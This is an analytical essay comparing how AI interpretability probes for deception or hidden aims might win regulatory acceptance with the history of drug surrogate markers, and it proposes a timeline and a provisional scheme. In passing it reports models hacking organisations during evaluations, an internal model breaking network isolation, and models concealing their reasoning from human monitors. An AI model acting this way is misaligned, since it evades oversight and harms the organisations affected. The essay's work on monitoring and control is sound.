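AI researchers can get some outcomes much faster than drug researchers can. Suppose a team needs 59 flawed models and 29 sound ones to measure a probe's error rates. If each takes a week to train and test, and the team handles four at a time, it will finish all 88 in 22 weeks. A trial that counts fractures can take three years, and SABRE, the bone density project, needed dozens of trials.

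Models are also easier to study than patients. A drug trial never shows how the same patient would have fared without the drug, but researchers can copy a model before they retrain it and compare the two versions. They can also measure a new marker in old cases. If they have kept the model and the text it was processing, they can run the text through again and record the activations, whereas a doctor can test a new blood marker on patients from ten years ago only if someone froze their blood. For example, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Anthropic could now try a new probe on those runs.

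Three organisations in 141,000 runs is also a low rate, and hidden aims may be rarer still. Acceptance is therefore likely to come much faster for AI than it did for drugs when researchers can produce the misbehaviour on demand. For a secret aim that arises by accident, acceptance could take longer than it did in osteoporosis research, which had hundreds of hip fractures to count.

Models also change quickly. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so SABRE could use old trials. A 22-week study that began when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have finished in July, three months after Opus 4.7 came out. The results might carry over to the newer model, but someone would have to check. This problem may be getting worse. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at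 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Pooling data held by rivals

SABRE spent about five years finding, obtaining and standardising data from some 15 companies. Fewer companies build the most advanced AI models, which should help, but their data are more sensitive. A rival could learn little about how to make a drug from patient records, but a rival with a copy of a model has the product itself. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that many developers hesitate to share information about their models, and that their test records are inconsistent and incomplete.

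Developers could avoid sharing most of their data. Analysts can estimate trial-level surrogacy using only each trial's effect on the marker, its effect on the outcome, the errors in both estimates and the correlation between those errors. Each developer could follow the same protocol on its own models and publish only these figures. A shared protocol would also prevent differences in measurement, which were one reason SABRE needed patient records.

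Someone independent would have to check the figures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which might be enough to do so. If other developers gave similar access, pooling results could take months instead of years. But the incentives to pay for shared work would be about as weak as they were for bone density. The pooled results would also validate only a method of building probes, because a probe fitted to one company's model does not work on another's. Each developer would still have to build and check its own.

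### Agreeing on a standard

Acceptance is unlikely to come faster for AI than it did for drugs. Regulators took fifteen and a half years after the first recognised case of torsades with terfenadine to agree on a common standard, even though they already knew what harm they were looking for. Carpenter and Ezell estimate that drug approval as a whole took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962.

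AI researchers have not yet agreed on what a good safety argument looks like, let alone on a threshold for a probe. Many favour the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers use the term while following little of the method. Aircraft engineers justify a plane's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, whereas AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. One AI safety case cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough.

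A probe reading could easily end up in a safety case in the same way. Feakins and his co-authors work in the older tradition, so they unsurprisingly prefer its methods. The disagreement will still take time to resolve, but a single company can adopt a rule for itself much sooner.

### Official review

The FDA took two years and four months to review SABRE's final package, but an AI developer can act without such a review. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October 2026, after an internal model broke through its network isolation. Anthropic has postponed its next round of pre-training and has held back new models from general release until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

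When the FDA accepted viral load, every company with an HIV drug could rely on it. Without such an authority, one developer's acceptance of a probe does not bind anyone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei asked in June 2026 for the US government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, which was far more than Washington was seriously considering. By November he was suggesting that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and partly on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. In the US, whether a model is held back still depends mostly on the developer's willingness.

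People also need time to understand the evidence, and faster experiments do not shorten that time. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that developers now make safety decisions under time pressure, using documents that AI has helped to write. Such a document can be coherent even if nobody involved understands the system. They propose requiring decision-makers to explain the safety argument, predict what would happen in new situations and list what they do not understand. They worked through two scenarios on paper but have not tested real decision-makers. An executive would probably need longer to pass such a test on a deception probe than the probe takes to run.

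### Recovering from a failure

Fluoride failed in 1990, and the FDA did not qualify hip density as a surrogate endpoint until 2025. After a failure, drug researchers had to test more drugs to learn whether the marker was the problem. AI researchers can keep the model that a probe failed to flag, run it again and look for what the probe missed. They might have a better probe within days.

It would be harder to know whether the new probe had solved the problem, because training can change a model in ways that defeat a test. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models have concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The report concerns what the models wrote, not their activations. If activations can become misleading in the same way, the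 new probe might work on the old model and fail on the next one.

AI researchers will therefore probably find the cause of a failure faster than drug researchers did, but they may not regain people's trust any faster. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the most severe AI harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. Drug regulators, by contrast, were able to learn from their failures and try again.

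### Must the evidence end in behaviour?

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that decision-makers are unlikely to take strong action, such as withdrawing a model, based only on evidence from the model's internals. Redwood describes a hypothetical tool that predicts that a model's action would have terrible consequences, and that these would not be accidental. Nobody can follow how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. Redwood thinks decision-makers would not be convinced, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. It expects the same response to a deception probe that gives higher scores when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

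The essay allows some exceptions:

- An internal finding can lead researchers to behavioural evidence, such as an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible. They must not search too hard, though, because enough searching might make any model look bad.
- Researchers might decode reasoning that looks malign and also predicts what the model does. This evidence is partly behavioural.
- A developer can commit itself in advance to act on a reading, perhaps through a binding contract. The reading then does not have to persuade anyone at the time.

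Redwood also thinks internal evidence could help staff choose cheaper precautions, such as closer monitoring.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this argument. The incidents KTVU lists involve things models did or apparently tried to do, such as breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI's pause in September also followed observed behaviour. Anthropic's postponement of pre-training fits less well, since no particular incident prompted it. Developers may need less persuading to delay a model than to withdraw one.

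The drug record partly supports Redwood, because regulators' lasting trust in markers came from data on real outcomes. But those outcomes came from earlier drugs, so regulators can refuse a new drug because of its effect on the QT interval alone. By analogy, a probe with a good record on earlier models could justify action against a model that has not yet misbehaved. This counts against Redwood's claim that even very strong empirical support would not be enough.

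However, regulators adopted the QT rule only after patients had died, and it lets companies know in advance which results will count against them. In Redwood's terms, the rule is a prior commitment. The essay treats such commitments as an exception, but they are normal practice in medicine. Redwood is probably right that a surprising new finding about one model would not persuade a divided company to withdraw it. The argument is weaker when a probe already has a track record and a rule sets the response to a high score.

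### One stream of evidence, or the gate?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence about a model's internals is useful, but argues against making it the condition for allowing people to use the model. Hospitals don't need a theory of how surgeons' brains work to let them operate, because surgeons have to pass examinations, answer for mistakes and stop practising if they lose their licence.

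Under one proposal, internal evidence would be one of four kinds considered, alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. Permission would apply to a particular use, since a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment the proposal cites, consultants using AI did better than those without it on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's ability.

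They then require six things of each use: a defined domain, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each scores 1 if it is in place and 0 if it is not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

$$\text{VC}_{\min}=\min(v_1,v_2,\dots,v_6)$$

A single score of zero blocks the use, however good the other evidence is. This rule is stricter than the FDA's practice with medical devices that use AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 such devices in which the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of performance after release, so on that evidence the other 630 would fail.

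Their main evidence against relying on internals is a study of a medical AI model, which found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in the model's activations and how well the model's output reflected that hazard. This is a good reason not to treat a reassuring reading of a model's internals as proof of good behaviour. It is a weaker objection to using a probe as a warning, since the activations held information that the output lacked.

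Drug regulators sometimes judge whether a drug works by a single marker, such as blood pressure. But they still ask for evidence on side effects and manufacturing, so the marker is never the only condition for approval. In that sense, the record supports Konrad and colleagues.

Their approach works less well for hidden aims. A model that secretly works against its users could do so in every domain, so approving uses one at a time would not contain the problem. They concede that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect such aims, and that internal evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. In those cases, a bad internal reading should be able to block a release even if the model passes every behavioural test.

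### Would drug-style approval suit frontier AI?

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test a product before its next step and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. They find that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, lacks several conditions that make this work for drugs:

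| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | Further training or added software can change a model's risks |
| Known harms | Liver damage, for example, has established measures | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Companies register drugs under study with the FDA | Developers may test models without telling anyone |
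| Control over unapproved products | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Small or foreign developers may escape notice |
| Little risk from unreleased products | A failed drug can sit on a shelf | Someone could steal an unreleased model and use it |

They consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the greatest obstacles. Drug regulators work with large samples and harms they can count, whereas AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. A regulator can't validate an interpretability marker without knowing which outcome it should predict.

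Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements. Companies promised 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later. An earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) cites a later study in which more than seven in ten such commitments were late.

Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, did not rule out approval for AI. Only a few companies may be able to afford to train a frontier model, and training uses so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. Governments could also start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn which harms to measure. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic have made testing there easier to observe, but Anthropic invited them, and no regulator can yet require the same of its rivals.

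### A provisional scheme

Developers could start sooner by borrowing from accelerated approval. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, offer a useful model in their "Validity Case". An institution would state exactly what it infers from an AI system, give the evidence and its limits, and say what will happen if the evidence fails. It might then narrow the use, collect more data, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. They have in mind decisions about people, such as hiring, but a developer could do much the same for a probe:

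1. The developer accepts the probe for one narrow use, delaying the release of models built on a named base model. It may not use a low score to clear a model.
2. It publishes the score that triggers a delay and names the person who must act on it. This is the kind of prior commitment that Redwood describes.
3. A confirmatory study is already under way when the probe comes into use. Outside teams supply models with hidden flaws, and auditors investigate every model that passes. They judge the probe against behaviour, not against another internal reading.
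4. Acceptance ends after six months, or when a new base model arrives if that is sooner, unless the results justify renewing it.
5. If the probe misses too many flawed models or flags too many sound ones, outside evaluators withdraw it, and the developer reviews decisions that relied on it.

Six months is a short deadline, but the 22-week study above would fit within it. It also avoids a deadline as distant as aducanumab's.

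A drug company with accelerated approval loses sales if the approval ends, so a firm deadline gives it a reason to finish the study. But an AI developer might prefer to let the study fail, because it would then lose a probe that can delay its releases. The scheme should therefore make releases harder when acceptance of a probe ends, for example by requiring longer behavioural tests until a working probe is available.

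### How long might it take?

The estimates below are inferences, not forecasts from any source. They compare the time to acceptance for hip bone density with that for two probes, one that can delay a release and one that can clear a model of a fairly common fault, such as cheating on programming tests. Either probe counts as accepted when several developers and an outside authority rely on it under a shared rule.

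| Step | Hip bone density | Probe that can delay a release | Probe that can clear a common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Already done | 3–9 months | 1–3 years |
| Pooling results | About 5 years | 6–18 months | 1–2 years |
| Agreeing on a rule | About 5 years, including analysis | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| Outside review | 2 years 4 months | 3–9 months | 1–2 years |
| **Total** | **About 12 years** | **2–5 years** | **5–11 years** |

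The upper estimate for agreeing on a rule for the first probe is based on the roughly two years the ICH took to finish E14. Clearing a model would take longer because researchers would have to test dozens of retraining methods and check the results on more than one generation of models. The steps could overlap, which would shorten the totals. In perhaps 6 to 18 months, a developer that skipped pooling and outside review could start using a probe as grounds for delaying its own releases.

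Even if AI systems did all the experiments for the first probe instantly, the total time would fall by only 3 to 9 months, or about 13% to 15%. Most of the time is spent getting companies to cooperate and people to agree.

The most important assumption is that flaws researchers plant in models resemble flaws that arise by accident. If they do, a probe that can clear a model of secret aims might also take 5 to 11 years to gain acceptance. If they don't, researchers would have to wait for natural cases, and there may be no realistic upper limit on how long acceptance for this use would take. If 1 in every 100 released models had a secret aim and the industry released 100 models a year, collecting 59 examples would take 59 years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

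The estimate for delaying a release depends less on this assumption, because a probe that catches only some kinds of flaw can still be worth acting on. But a public failure could change the estimate a lot. A probe that missed a dangerous model might lose developers' trust for years, as bone density lost the FDA's trust. A disaster that a probe had correctly predicted could have the opposite effect, since crises helped bring about the American drug laws of the 1930s and 1962.
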